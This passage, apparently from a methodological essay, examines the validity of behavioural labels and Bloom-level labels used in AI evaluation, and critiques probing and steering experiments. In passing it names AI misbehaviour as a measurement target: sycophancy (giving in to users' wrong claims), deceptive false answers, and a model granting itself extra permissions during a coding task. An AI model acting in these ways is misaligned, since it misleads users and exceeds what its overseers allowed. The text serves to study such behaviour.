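Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself, and that this holds for ratings of behavior as well as exams. The same labels can therefore be valid for identifying replies that contain praise but invalid for measuring sycophancy. Messick describes two main threats to validity. A measure can miss part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), as when sycophancy labels cover only flattery, or it can pick up something outside the construct (construct-irrelevant variance), as when they count ordinary politeness.

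### Perfect agreement on the wrong thing

Raters can agree perfectly on labels that are often wrong. Suppose two raters assign Bloom levels from a list of verbs on which "explain" always means Understand. If they follow the list exactly, their kappa will be 1, but they will get many of the levels wrong. *Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom's Taxonomy* (Larsen, Endo and Yee, 2022) found that such words are weak indicators of the level. Across 771 biology questions, each of the five most common prompt words, including "explain" and "describe", appeared at five or more of the six levels. The researchers classified each question as a whole, and their kappa before discussion was 0.70, lower than that of the raters using the list.

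*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible. Validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Two people with the same codebook are using very similar methods, so agreement between their labels is evidence of reliability under this definition.

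Campbell and Fiske illustrate the gap with a 1934 study that measured each personality trait in schoolchildren by both classmates' ratings and a word-association test.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Classmates' ratings of courtesy, reliability | 0.82 |
| Classmates' ratings of courtesy and of honesty | 0.74 |
| Courtesy by classmates' ratings and by word association | 0.13 |

The ratings of courtesy were reliable, but they were almost as closely related to ratings of honesty as to themselves. The children may have been rating how much they liked each classmate, which psychologists call a halo effect. Part of the fault lies with the word-association test, whose reliability for courtesy was only 0.28. Unreliable measures can't correlate strongly with anything, and the highest correlation to expect between two measures of the same trait is

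√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Here that is √(0.82 × 0.28), or about 0.48. The actual figure of 0.13 is far lower, so unreliability alone doesn't explain it.

### Kinds of validity evidence

Content evidence shows whether the labeled examples cover the whole construct. A power-seeking dataset might consist entirely of multiple-choice questions about whether a model would like more influence. Such a dataset would leave out what the model does when it has a chance to gain influence, such as giving itself extra permissions during a coding task. Experts usually judge coverage by comparing the examples with a definition. Messick thinks this comparison isn't enough, because a task can look relevant without involving the right processes.

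Convergent evidence for a label comes from measuring the same behavior in another way. If raters' sycophancy labels are valid, the models that receive them most often should also most often abandon a correct answer when a user objects. A program can count those reversals without relying on raters' judgment.

Discriminant evidence shows that the labels don't measure a related trait instead. For example, sycophancy is easy to confuse with politeness, though a polite reply can still contradict the user. Researchers could write replies in all four combinations of polite or curt and firm or yielding, then check whether the labels depend on yielding or on tone. Without this check, even strong convergent evidence can mislead. If the models that yield most are also the most polite, labels that measure politeness will also correlate with reversals.

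Response-process evidence concerns how an answer came about. With people, researchers can collect it by watching them work or asking them to think aloud. Cronbach and Meehl note that if students often fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score does not necessarily mean that they are bad at mathematics. Similarly, labeling every false answer from a model as deceptive would include honest mistakes, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. To help separate the two, researchers can ask the model the same question in a neutral setting. A model that answers correctly there, but falsely when it has a reason to mislead, is more likely to be deceptive than one that is wrong both times.

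Correlations can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Cronbach and Meehl use a creativity test as their example, but the same arithmetic applies to sycophancy. Suppose sycophancy grades correlate 0.40 with politeness, and researchers define sycophancy as independent of politeness. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variance in the grades is irrelevant to sycophancy. If the grades also correlate 0.60 with how often a reply abandons a correct answer, sycophancy may account for at least 36%. The share due to sycophancy is then between 36% and 84%. The lower limit is less certain, because the grades and the abandoned answers could have something other than sycophancy in common.

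Few alignment datasets come with this kind of evidence, but psychologists have begun to work on it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) present a measure of sycophancy that they describe as psychometrically validated.

### Do Bloom's levels describe how students think?

A Bloom's taxonomy label on a test item is a prediction of the thinking students will use to answer it. In 1997, Mark Gierl tested such predictions by asking 30 seventh-graders to think aloud while they solved items from a large-scale mathematics test, then classifying their thinking with a codebook based on the taxonomy. According to *Using of structural equation modeling techniques in cognitive levels validation* (Ćurković, 2012), the students' thinking matched what the item writers had expected about 54% of the time. Gierl concluded that the taxonomy does not give writers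 an accurate model of the thinking their items will produce.

The match could be this low for several reasons. The writers may have misjudged some items. Students may also have solved the same item in different ways, so no single label could be right for all of them. The classifications of students' spoken thoughts were also labels, and errors in them could explain some of the mismatches. Better training for item writers would help only with the misjudged items.

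In a study by Lipscomb that Ćurković summarizes, college teachers classified 18 questions. Some used Bloom's taxonomy, and others used a six-point scale from "simple" to "complex". The two groups' classifications did not differ detectably. With only 18 questions, the study could easily have missed a difference, but it provides no evidence that the taxonomy's definitions add anything to an intuitive judgment of complexity.

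The other comparison, described by Dempster and Kirby, is an earlier one in which Dempster compared South Africa's national school-leaving exam with the Cambridge A-level and the International Baccalaureate. On a three-level version of Bloom's taxonomy, the Baccalaureate gave a large share of its marks for recall, much like the South African exam. This was surprising because the Baccalaureate's curriculum seemed to have the greatest depth. Dempster then rated the exams again with a scale called CRAS, which scores each task from 1 to 4 on complexity, resources, abstractness and the strategy it requires. This time the Baccalaureate scored highest on all four. Both scales are supposed to measure the demand an exam makes on students' thinking, so their disagreement is a failure of convergent evidence. Dempster and Kirby attribute it to Bloom-type scales ignoring how complex, abstract or technical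 the subject matter is, which in Messick's terms would be construct underrepresentation.

### Complexity and difficulty

One reason the scales disagree is that "demanding" can mean complex or difficult. Complexity depends on the kind of thinking a task requires, and difficulty on how many people fail at it. Reciting the fiftieth digit of pi requires only recall, but hardly anyone can do it. The South African essay question on population growth and the environment belongs at the top of Bloom's taxonomy, but most students find it easy. Dempster and Kirby say it would score low on CRAS because the subject is not abstract, the exam supplies most of the material, and teachers coach students in the strategy.

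Difficulty also depends on who takes the test and how much they have practiced. A label meant to describe complexity shouldn't change because a class has practiced the essay for a year, unless the students can now recall the answer.

Cognitive level and difficulty should still be related, since complex tasks offer more ways to go wrong. *Measuring cognitive levels in high-stakes testing* (2025) tested for this relationship in the answers of 1,000 applicants to English PhD programs in Iran. Six experts classified the 30 multiple-choice questions in the entrance exam's general English section and found only three levels: Remember, Understand and Analyze. These levels accounted for about 45% of the variation in difficulty between questions, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.67.

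The difference in difficulty was between recall and everything else, because the estimated effects of Understand and Analyze were identical. The strength of the link, taken alone, seems about right for a valid measure of complexity. Cronbach and Meehl warn that a correlation can be too high as well as too low, and a near-perfect one would suggest that the experts had merely been labeling difficulty. But the link may be partly a result of how the labels were chosen. The researchers used software to suggest changes to each expert's labels based on the applicants' answers, accepted changes that had enough support from the experts, and chose the set of labels that fit those answers best. They did not calculate agreement between the experts. Other studies they cite found no consistent relationship between Bloom levels and difficulty.

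### Do the levels form a hierarchy?

Bloom's group intended the original levels to be cumulative, so that each one requires the ones below it. Numbering the levels from 1 to 6, giving raters partial credit for near misses, or steering a model "up" the taxonomy makes sense only if the levels have an order.

The early evidence supported part of the hierarchy. In 1966 Kropp and Stoker gave students aged 15 to 17 four tests, each with a separate section for every level. Ćurković reports that the results fit a cumulative order for the first four levels (knowledge, comprehension, application and analysis) but not for synthesis and evaluation. Madaus, Woods and Nuttall reanalyzed the data in 1973 and found a Y-shaped structure, with the first three levels as the stem, analysis as one branch, and synthesis and evaluation as the other. Larsen and colleagues describe later work that found direct links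 between nonadjacent levels. The 2001 revision swapped the top two levels and loosened the hierarchy, so students may not need to master a simple level before a more complex one.

Ćurković tested whether the levels could be told apart, using the answers of 9,626 Croatian students to a final-year mathematics exam. The exam's writers had assigned each of the 45 items to knowledge, comprehension or application. The estimated correlations between the three levels were 0.96 to 0.98, which suggests that the exam measured a single ability. If the levels were separate abilities, some students should have been noticeably better at one than at another.

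Ćurković thinks the most likely explanation is how the authors chose the questions. They favored types that had separated strong students from weak ones in earlier years, which tends to leave questions that all measure the same thing. Another reason for caution is that two kinds of thinking can be different even if the same students are good at both, just as running and jumping are different although good runners are often good jumpers. So the study is stronger evidence against treating the levels as separate abilities of students than against using them to describe questions.

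The Iranian study reports some support for a hierarchy. Its statistical model estimated which levels each applicant had mastered.

| Levels mastered | Share of applicants | Fits a strict hierarchy? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | Yes |
| Remember only | 12% | Yes |
| Remember and Understand | 7% | Yes |
| All three | 22% | Yes |
| Understand and Analyze, but not Remember | 14% | No |
| Other combinations | 6% | No |

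About 80% of the applicants fit the hierarchy. However, 61% had mastered either everything or nothing, which a single general ability would explain equally well. The other 39% are more informative because they had mastered some levels but not others, and half of them broke the order. The study also reports that 56% of applicants had mastered Remember, 39% Understand and 28% Analyze, which is the order a hierarchy predicts. But adding up the groups in its own results gives 43%, 47% and 39%, so more applicants had mastered Understand than Remember. *Measuring cognitive levels in high-stakes testing* acknowledges that it did not test the hierarchy independently.

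Together, these studies support a rough distinction between recall and more complex thinking, and perhaps an order among the lower levels, but they do not justify treating the six levels as evenly spaced steps on one scale.

### From students to models

Using Bloom labels on a language model also assumes that the model works through a question as a student would. Dempster and Kirby cite Pollitt and colleagues, who define cognitive demand as the mental processes that a "typical student is assumed to have to carry out" to complete a task. The label therefore describes a question in relation to a typical student. It's uncertain whether even real students use those processes, and a model may reach the answer in a completely different way.

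The clearest example is a question whose answer the model saw during training. Designing an experiment counts as Create for a student who has to invent one, but a model that has read hundreds of similar designs may be able to reproduce one. A rater can ask a lecturer what students have already seen, but nobody can easily list everything relevant in a model's training data.

This affects how to interpret Raimondi and Gabbrielli's experiment, in which they steered a model toward Create. Their vector may reflect the kind of thinking that Create questions require, but it could also reflect what such questions usually ask for, such as a plan or a design. A probe trained on the same labels can't distinguish these explanations. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns against assuming from the start that a model's behavior matches our intuitions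 about human behavior.

Researchers can test the assumption by changing details that shouldn't matter to someone solving the problem as intended. Kearns cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly altered models' scores. Newer models may be less sensitive, but the method can still show whether a given model depends on familiar wording. A model's written reasoning is the nearest equivalent to a student thinking aloud, but it is weaker evidence because it may not reflect the process that determines the model's answer.

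Labels that describe a model's own replies mostly avoid this problem, except when the name of the behavior implies a motive. A model that endorses a user's false claim may be trying to please the user or may believe the claim, and the wording of the reply can be the same in both cases.

### How often benchmarks provide evidence of validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well the creators of language model benchmarks justify what they claim to measure. The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer used a codebook to record the article's definition of the phenomenon to be measured, its tasks and scoring,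 and its claims about the results.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% of benchmarks |
| Definition was contested | 47.8% of those definitions |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of benchmarks |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% of benchmarks |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% of benchmarks |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% of benchmarks |

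The 53.4% figure is a lenient count, since it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design better captured what users want. Only about a third compared their benchmark with similar ones, as convergent evidence requires. Alignment benchmarks made up 8.1% of the total, and Bean and colleagues single them out for often targeting properties without an agreed definition, such as harmlessness.

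These percentages also depend on labels. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 articles, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524, which is only moderate. Small differences between the figures therefore mean little, though coding errors are unlikely to explain the low rate of statistical testing. The review also left out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, including some influential ones.

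Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, to show how to examine a benchmark more closely. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems. Its creators make the broader claim that it can be used to study reasoning, but the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that they had seen some of the originals in training. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the component skills separately and keeping some questions private.

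Kearns tries to quantify construct validity by analyzing many benchmark scores together. Psychologists do something similar with latent factor models, which assume that a few hidden abilities, plus measurement error, produce a person's scores on many tests. When researchers apply these models to AI systems, the main "ability" they find is often a proxy for system size, because larger systems do better at almost everything. Computer scientists use a different approach that accounts for size but ignores measurement error.

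Kearns combines the two in a structured capabilities model, where size influences a set of hidden capabilities and those capabilities determine the scores, with some error. It fit results from a public leaderboard better than a standard latent factor model, after allowing for complexity. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis more accurately than the computer scientists' approach.

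This is useful evidence that benchmarks have something in common beyond model size, but it doesn't show what they share. Researchers have to interpret the statistical factor, and their interpretation needs its own evidence. The method also deals with capabilities, not behaviors like sycophancy, but size could distort comparisons between behavioral labels in the same way. If larger models are both more polite and more sycophantic, the two labels will correlate across models even if raters distinguish them perfectly.

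### Prediction without a settled construct

A label may still be practically useful if it predicts something of interest, even if it doesn't measure the behavior it names. Cronbach and Meehl accept this reasoning for some purposes. An employer who tests applicants by having them manipulate blocks doesn't need to know what ability the test measures if the scores predict who will do the job well. Messick similarly accepts difficult reading passages in a test that only has to predict success at a job involving difficult reading, though he considers them a flaw in a test of subject knowledge.

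By the same reasoning, a company could train a probe on rough sycophancy labels and use it to choose conversations to review. If the flagged conversations contain many more bad answers than the others, the probe is useful even if nobody can say exactly what it detects. The company would need to measure bad answers separately from the sycophancy labels, because predicting more of those labels would not show that the probe finds bad answers.

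The argument weakens when conditions change. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a counselor usually has to use a test to predict behavior in situations where nobody has measured its accuracy, and so has to rely on a theory of what the test measures. Similarly, a probe that works on customer-service chats may not work on medical advice, or on the next version of the model.

The argument is even weaker for steering, which changes behavior instead of predicting it. If a model often compliments users when it gives in to their wrong claims, a probe that detects compliments will help find those cases, but steering the model away from compliments may not make it give in any less often.

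But researchers don't need a settled construct before they begin. Cronbach and Meehl compare developing a construct to the history of temperature. People first judged heat by touch, and they came to trust the thermometer partly because it agreed with touch. It then proved more consistent than touch and revealed regularities such as stable melting points, and eventually people used it to correct their own impressions. A rough sycophancy label could start the same process if researchers keep comparing it with other measures and revise it when the results disagree.

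## Labels that track surface cues instead of the behavior

A surface cue is a feature of a text, such as a verb or an opening compliment, that often accompanies a behavior but isn't part of it. When labels track a cue, a probe can predict them accurately and a steering vector can shift the probe's predictions, even if neither has much to do with the behavior. Raimondi and Gabbrielli's experiment steering a model toward Create may have this problem, because many of its labels probably come from a list of verbs.

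Raimondi and Gabbrielli tested whether language models represent the cognitive complexity of a question. They gave 1,128 questions, 188 at each Bloom level, to four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each question they recorded the activations at the last token, the only position at which the model has processed the entire question. They trained a separate probe for each layer on 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%. Accuracy started low, reached about 90% near the fifth layer in most of the models, and stayed there, compared with about 17% for guessing.

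A probe can predict these labels 90% of the time, but trained people rarely agree that closely when choosing among six levels. Random errors by raters limit a probe's accuracy, so the labels must follow some regular pattern, which could be either complexity or wording.

### Where the labels came from

Raimondi and Gabbrielli combined two existing datasets, then discarded questions until every Bloom level had the same number. One dataset is EduQG (Hadifar, Bitew and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 3,397 multiple-choice questions from OpenStax's free textbooks. Hadifar and colleagues report that they obtained Bloom levels for 903 of the questions from OpenStax. They measured how well two people agreed on which textbook paragraphs support an answer (kappa was 0.8), but report no such check for the Bloom levels. Raimondi and Gabbrielli describe the levels as expert-verified. Educators wrote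 and reviewed the questions, but Hadifar and colleagues don't say who assigned the levels or how.

None of the 903 questions is at the Evaluate or Create level. Hadifar and colleagues think this is because they left out mathematical, hypothetical and opinion-based questions.

The other dataset consists of questions from students rather than teachers. *Dataset of computer science course queries from students* (Zaman, Islam and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,811 questions that 126 students in Bangladesh typed into a web application before and after class. An algorithm then scored each question by comparing its words with lists of verbs for the six Bloom levels.

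These totals show how many questions must have come from the keyword-scored dataset.

| Level | Questions in the experiment | Available in EduQG | Fewest that came from the keyword-scored dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 188 | 660 | 0 |
| Understand | 188 | 114 | 74 |
| Apply | 188 | 110 | 78 |
| Analyze | 188 | 19 | 169 |
| Evaluate | 188 | 0 | 188 |
| Create | 188 | 0 | 188 |
| Total | 1,128 | 903 | 697 (62%) |

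On these counts, every Evaluate and Create label comes from the keyword-scored dataset. This is an inference, since Raimondi and Gabbrielli don't report how many questions they took from each source. EduQG also contains each question in two forms, as an ordinary question and as a fill-in-the-gap sentence. If they used both, EduQG could supply all the Understand and Apply questions and 38 of the Analyze ones, but still none at Evaluate or Create. That would lower the minimum to 526 (47%). The inference would fail if they used a later version of EduQG with different counts, or if somebody relabeled the questions, though they mention no relabeling.

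Anyone with the final 1,128 questions could check this by matching each question to its source. Zaman and colleagues have published their verb lists and scoring code, so a reader could also count how many of the labels can be reproduced from the verbs alone.

### How a verb becomes a Bloom level

Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that the same verb can belong to several levels, but their algorithm always assigns it to the level where it is most common. The algorithm also matches every form of the verb anywhere in the question, even where the verb doesn't describe the task. If the list has "design" under Create, "Who designed the first compiler?" gets the same points as a request to design one.

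A question gets 10 points for a Remember verb, 20 for Understand, 20 for Apply, 25 for Analyze, 35 for Evaluate and 40 for Create. The points add up, so a question with verbs from all six levels would score the maximum of 150, and different combinations of levels can give the same total. The points were different in the first version of the data, Zaman's *Dataset of Computer Science Course Queries from Students* (2024), which gave 5, 10, 15, 20, 20 and 30.

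| Total score | Levels that produce it under the published article's points | Levels that produce it under the first release's points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Understand, or Apply | Analyze, or Evaluate, or Remember + Apply |
| 35 | Evaluate, or Remember + Analyze | Only combinations, such as Remember + Create |
| 40 | Create, or Understand + Apply | Only combinations, such as Analyze + Evaluate |

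Raimondi and Gabbrielli write that the scores map onto Bloom's levels, but they don't say how. If they converted totals into levels, a question that asks how to explain and use a stack could be labeled Create, because its Understand verb and Apply verb add up to 40. If they instead used the highest-level verb in the text, they would avoid this mistake, but the label would still depend only on verbs.

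### What the steering vector may encode

The case for doubting the steering vector rests on five premises:

1. EduQG has no Create questions, so all the Create questions come from the students' dataset.
2. Scores in the students' dataset depend only on which verbs a question contains.
3. Raimondi and Gabbrielli derived the Create labels from those scores.
4. They built the steering vector by subtracting the average activation of questions at a lower level from the average for Create questions.
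5. A model's activations reflect a question's words, subject and style as well as the thinking it demands.

If all five premises are true, the vector may encode the verbs that led to the Create label, or differences between the two datasets, instead of cognitive complexity. The third premise is the least certain because the rule for turning scores into levels is missing. The others follow from the published descriptions or are hard to dispute.

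The vector may still contain information about complexity. A question with the verb "design" often asks for a design, so the keyword labels are probably better than chance. But the link between verbs and levels is loose, as Larsen and colleagues found for biology questions.

The difference between the datasets should affect some vectors more than others. EduQG contains textbook questions on subjects like biology, law and American history, while the students asked mostly about computer science, in their own words. Let d be the average activation of the students' questions minus that of the textbook questions. If a share s of the questions at the lower level come from textbooks, the vector from that level to Create contains

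s × d

in addition to anything that comes from verbs or complexity. For Remember, s could be as high as 1, because EduQG has more than enough questions to fill that level. For Analyze it is at most 0.10, or 0.20 if both forms of each question were available. For Evaluate it is 0.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli report that steering raised the probe-predicted level from every starting level below Create, including Evaluate. The difference between datasets could explain much of the shift from Remember, but it can't explain the shift from Evaluate. Verbs could explain the shifts from every one of these levels.

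### What the controls exclude

Raimondi and Gabbrielli recognized that verbs might explain their results and ran three checks. They trained one classifier on TF-IDF, which represents a question by the words it contains and gives more weight to rare ones. They trained another on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a sentence's meaning. They also compared question lengths across levels.

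| Input | Accuracy on the six levels |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 17% |
| Sentence embeddings | 61% |
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 73% |
| Model activations | About 90% |

Zaman and colleagues conclude from the gap between the word classifier's 73% and the probes' 90% that simple word features don't fully explain the probes' success. That is true of the word features this classifier could learn from about 900 training questions. But the classifier has no built-in information that "design", "designing" and "devise" are related, and it can't use a verb that never appeared in training. A language model represents related words similarly, so a probe trained on examples of "design" labeled as Create can often recognize "devise" too. The paper's verb file is about 15 kilobytes, enough for more than a thousand word forms, and many of them would appear rarely or never in the training questions.

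The 73% is therefore a lower limit on how well words predict the labels. For the keyword-scored questions, the upper limit is close to 100%, because a program scored them from words alone. A better control would use Zaman and colleagues' own verb lists as the classifier's input. If that classifier matched the probe, the activations would add nothing beyond the verbs.

Word frequencies also predicted the labels better than sentence embeddings did. This fits the verb explanation, since an embedding summarizes a sentence and can lose individual words. But the evidence is weak, because many embeddings mainly capture the topic and may omit the kind of thinking a question requires.

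The length check is more convincing. Length did not differ significantly between levels, though only narrowly (p = 0.053), and no two levels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The lengths may still not be equal, but with more than a thousand questions, a difference large enough to produce 90% accuracy would have been obvious, so length is an unlikely explanation.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli also take the low accuracy in the first layers as a sign that the model has to compute complexity. But they read the activations at the last token, which is often a question mark. At first, that position contains no information about a verb at the beginning of the question, and the model needs a few layers to move it there. A probe for whether the question contains "design" would probably also start near chance and improve quickly.

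The probes mostly confused neighboring levels and never mistook Remember for Create, which Raimondi and Gabbrielli take as evidence that the model represents the levels in order. The two datasets could produce some of this pattern if most Remember questions came from textbooks and all the Create ones from students. But a classifier based on word frequencies should also detect the difference in subject matter, and its mistakes were more scattered. That is some evidence for their interpretation, or at least against the idea that the probes only recognized the dataset.

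They also measured the distance between the average activations of neighboring levels and found that it grew from layer to layer. They call this evidence independent of the probe, but it depends on the same labels, and questions grouped by verb would also have different averages. Activations also tend to grow larger in later layers, because each layer adds to them, so the distances can grow even when the groups overlap just as much.

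### Steering measured with the same labels

Raimondi and Gabbrielli ran the steering experiment on one of the four models, Qwen3 4B. They added the vector toward Create and checked which level the probe then predicted. The shift was partial. The prediction rose by 1 to 1.5 levels on average, compared with the 3 levels it would have risen if every question below Create had moved all the way up.

The probe and the vector come from the same labels, which makes a rise almost certain. Consider a probe that separates Create from one lower level, with a raw score of w·h + b for an activation h. Adding the steering vector v at strength α changes the score to

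w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)

Since v is the difference between the two groups' average activations, w·v is the difference between their average scores. If Create questions score 3 on average and Remember questions score −3, then w·v is 6, and at α = 1 the average Remember question moves from −3 to 3. Regardless of what the labels mean, the probe's estimated probability of Create rises from 5% to 95%.

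Even random labels could produce this effect. Qwen3 4B's activations have 2,560 entries at each layer, more than the number of training questions, so a probe could learn to separate two random groups of the questions. A vector built from the same two groups would then raise the probe's score. The real probes' accuracy on new questions rules out random labels, but the labels could still track verbs instead of the behavior.

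The calculation is exact when the probe reads the layer where the vector was added. If the probe reads a later layer, a rise in its score shows that the change survived the layers in between. That is slightly more informative, but the model could pass along information about verbs as easily as information about complexity.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli accept that the shift in the probe's prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" to show that steering changes the model's reasoning. They say no available classifier can reliably assign Bloom levels to a model's free-form text, so they examined some outputs themselves. In one example about graphs, the unsteered model generates questions about how a histogram differs from a bar chart and how to choose a scale, while the steered model generates questions about the graph's key features and how to interpret its data. Raimondi and Gabbrielli see this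 as a shift toward analysis and interpretation, but comparing two kinds of graph also involves analysis, and neither set of questions asks anyone to create anything.

Stronger steering gives a clearer reason to doubt that the probe measures success. At a strength of 5, the model began to repeat words, but the probe's predicted level kept rising. When Raimondi and Gabbrielli added the vector at a deep layer, the output became a string of doubled words, yet the probe still predicted a higher level. No reader would call this text more complex. A model rater could grade the steered text in place of the probe, but it might also respond to verbs.

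### Steering toward a word instead of better reasoning

The same problem can arise when researchers steer a model toward correct answers. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a vector that seemed to repair a failure of logic. They gave models pairs of statements and asked whether the first entails or contradicts the second. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice".

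Yuan and Vlachos mainly tested Llama 3.2 1B, which answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got nearly all the entailment questions right and all 4,957 contradiction questions wrong. They collected 100 correct answers to contradiction questions by showing the model examples first, and 100 wrong answers without examples. They subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the average for the correct ones and added the resulting vector at layer 13 of 16. The model then answered every contradiction question correctly, and its answers to entailment questions didn't change.

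Those answers stayed the same because Yuan and Vlachos had added the vector only to contradiction questions. Anything that made the model write "contradiction" would have had the same result. The vector was likely to do this because it was built from correct answers that all ended in "contradiction" and wrong answers that all ended in "entailment", so sorting the activations by correctness was the same as sorting them by final word.

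To find out what the vector did, they applied it to questions about rules the model had already mastered, a test they call cross-rule transfer. On 500 entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 wrong answers were "contradiction". These errors would be expected if the vector favored a particular word, but not if it improved the model's logic.

Changing where they added the vector gave further evidence. The model still got every contradiction question right when they added it only at the answer word, but got none right when they added it only while the model was writing out its reasoning. Directly raising the model's score for the word "contradiction", without changing its activations, gave the same accuracy as the vector on the original questions and on three other reasoning tests. On naturally worded sentence pairs, steering reduced accuracy from at least 95% to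 35.4% on questions the model could already answer.

Yuan and Vlachos ran their main test at a strength of 1.5 and write that no strength repaired the contradictions without harming the entailments. Yet they also list 100% accuracy on the original mixture of questions at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, apparently with the vector added to every question. If those figures are right, the model could already distinguish the two kinds of question and only needed a small push toward the word it underused. The vector would still favor a word, but it would be useful at low strengths. Repeating the cross-rule test at those strengths would show which account is correct.

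To run the test, researchers find related tasks on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate, apply the vector to all of them, measure how much accuracy falls, and check whether the new errors favor the answer the vector was meant to promote. Yuan and Vlachos classify a vector that leaves accuracy at 95% or more as a genuine repair, but a vector too weak to do anything would also pass. A pass is meaningful only if the same vector, at the same strength, also improves the task it was built for.

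If researchers build a steering vector against sycophancy from conversations in which the user is wrong, the vector may encode disagreement, because the non-sycophantic replies all disagree with the user. Applying it to conversations in which the user is right would show whether the model now contradicts correct statements too. A vector toward Create can be tested on plain factual questions that the model answers well without steering. If the steered model responds to "What is the capital of Peru?" by proposing a project, the vector has changed the form of the answer regardless of what the question requires.

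Researchers can also try to remove a known cue from a vector. If u is the direction of the cue, the corrected vector is

v′ = v − [(v·u) ÷ (u·u)]u

which leaves nothing along u. Yuan and Vlachos suggest this for the direction of the answer word. It works well if the cue and the behavior have perpendicular directions. If they overlap, the correction removes part of the behavior as well, and it can't remove a cue that nobody has thought of. They also suggest balancing the examples before building the vector, so that both groups contain the same answer words. For Bloom labels, this would mean choosing Create questions and lower-level questions that use the same verbs.

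### Tests that separate the cue from the behavior

The most direct way to test a probe is to vary the verb and the task separately. Researchers could write a set of questions like these in which half the Create tasks lack a Create verb and half the recall tasks contain one.

| | Recall task | Create task |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "design" | Who designed the first compiler? | Design a waiting list for a clinic that sees urgent patients first but never leaves anyone waiting all day. |
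| Doesn't contain "design" | Who wrote the first compiler? | A clinic sees urgent patients first, but nobody should wait all day. How could its waiting list work? |

Within each row, the task changes but the presence of the verb does not. If the probe tracks complexity, its predictions should differ between the columns and stay about the same between the rows. If it tracks verbs, the opposite should happen. Suppose it predicts Create for 90% of top-row questions and 20% of bottom-row questions, whatever the task. The verb would then explain the whole difference of 70 percentage points. A real test would need many sets like this with different verbs and subjects, because the questions in any single set could differ in other ways. For example, the Create questions in the table are longer than the recall questions, so researchers would also have to match length.

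Training on one dataset and testing on another can show whether a probe has learned something specific to the first dataset. Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026) did this with text classifiers in *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, using five collections totaling 4,179 questions. One classifier used word frequencies with extra weight on verbs. The other was BERT, a small language model that they trained further on the labeled questions. They scored both with F1, which combines the share of questions assigned to a Bloom level that belong there with the share of that level's questions that the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1.

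| Classifier | F1 on new questions from the same dataset | F1 on other datasets | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb-weighted word frequencies | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.25 |
| BERT | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.31 to 0.76 | 0.28 |

BERT had the best score, 0.91, on held-out questions from the 1,200-question dataset it was trained on, but it scored between 0.52 and 0.68 on the four other datasets. A probe with 90% accuracy on a random fifth of its own dataset could drop as much on other datasets.

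Faraji and colleagues attribute the drop to the subjectivity of Bloom labels, which they say depend on the teacher. Differences between teachers probably contribute, but a classifier can also fail because the new questions cover subjects missing from its training data. GPT-5, which was not trained on any of the five datasets, scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on each from instructions alone. The labels must therefore have a lot in common, and part of the drop must come from what the classifiers learned.

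The datasets also have their own verb conventions. Faraji and colleagues gave GPT-5 selected examples from each dataset. Adding a list of the dataset's typical verbs for each level then raised the score by up to 0.05, but by 0.01 or less on three of the five datasets. This suggests that verbs influence the labels more in some datasets than in others, or that GPT-5 had already picked up the convention from the examples.

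Raimondi and Gabbrielli could run only part of this test with their two sources. They could train a probe on the students' questions and test it on EduQG for Remember, Understand and Apply, but EduQG has only 19 Analyze questions and none at higher levels. Testing the direction toward Create would require another dataset, with levels that people assigned after reading each question in full. A simpler first step would be to build both the probe and the vector from the students' questions alone, which would remove the difference between datasets but not the influence of the verbs.

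New human labels can help show whether the probe has learned complexity or only the verbs that the keyword rule uses. Researchers could draw a sample of questions, hide their scores and sources, and ask at least two people to assign Bloom levels independently. The most informative questions would be those where the raters agree with each other but not with the keyword label. Suppose the raters agree that 80 of 188 Create questions belong at a lower level. If the probe, trained without those questions, still classifies 72 of the 80 as Create, it is reproducing the keyword rule's mistakes. If it gives most of the 80 the level that the raters chose, it has learned something about complexity despite the flawed labels.

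The new raters could also rely on single words, as some of Semsar and Casagrand's raters did, so people and a keyword list may agree because both rely on the same words. Including the reworded questions in the sample would reveal this, because a rater who relies on verbs would label "Who designed the first compiler?" as Create.

To test steering, raters should read steered and unsteered answers to the same questions in random order, without knowing which are steered, and record each answer's Bloom level and whether it makes sense. A control vector of the same length as the steering vector, built from questions that contain Create verbs but require only recall, would show how much of any improvement comes from the verbs.

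## Disagreement that is not error

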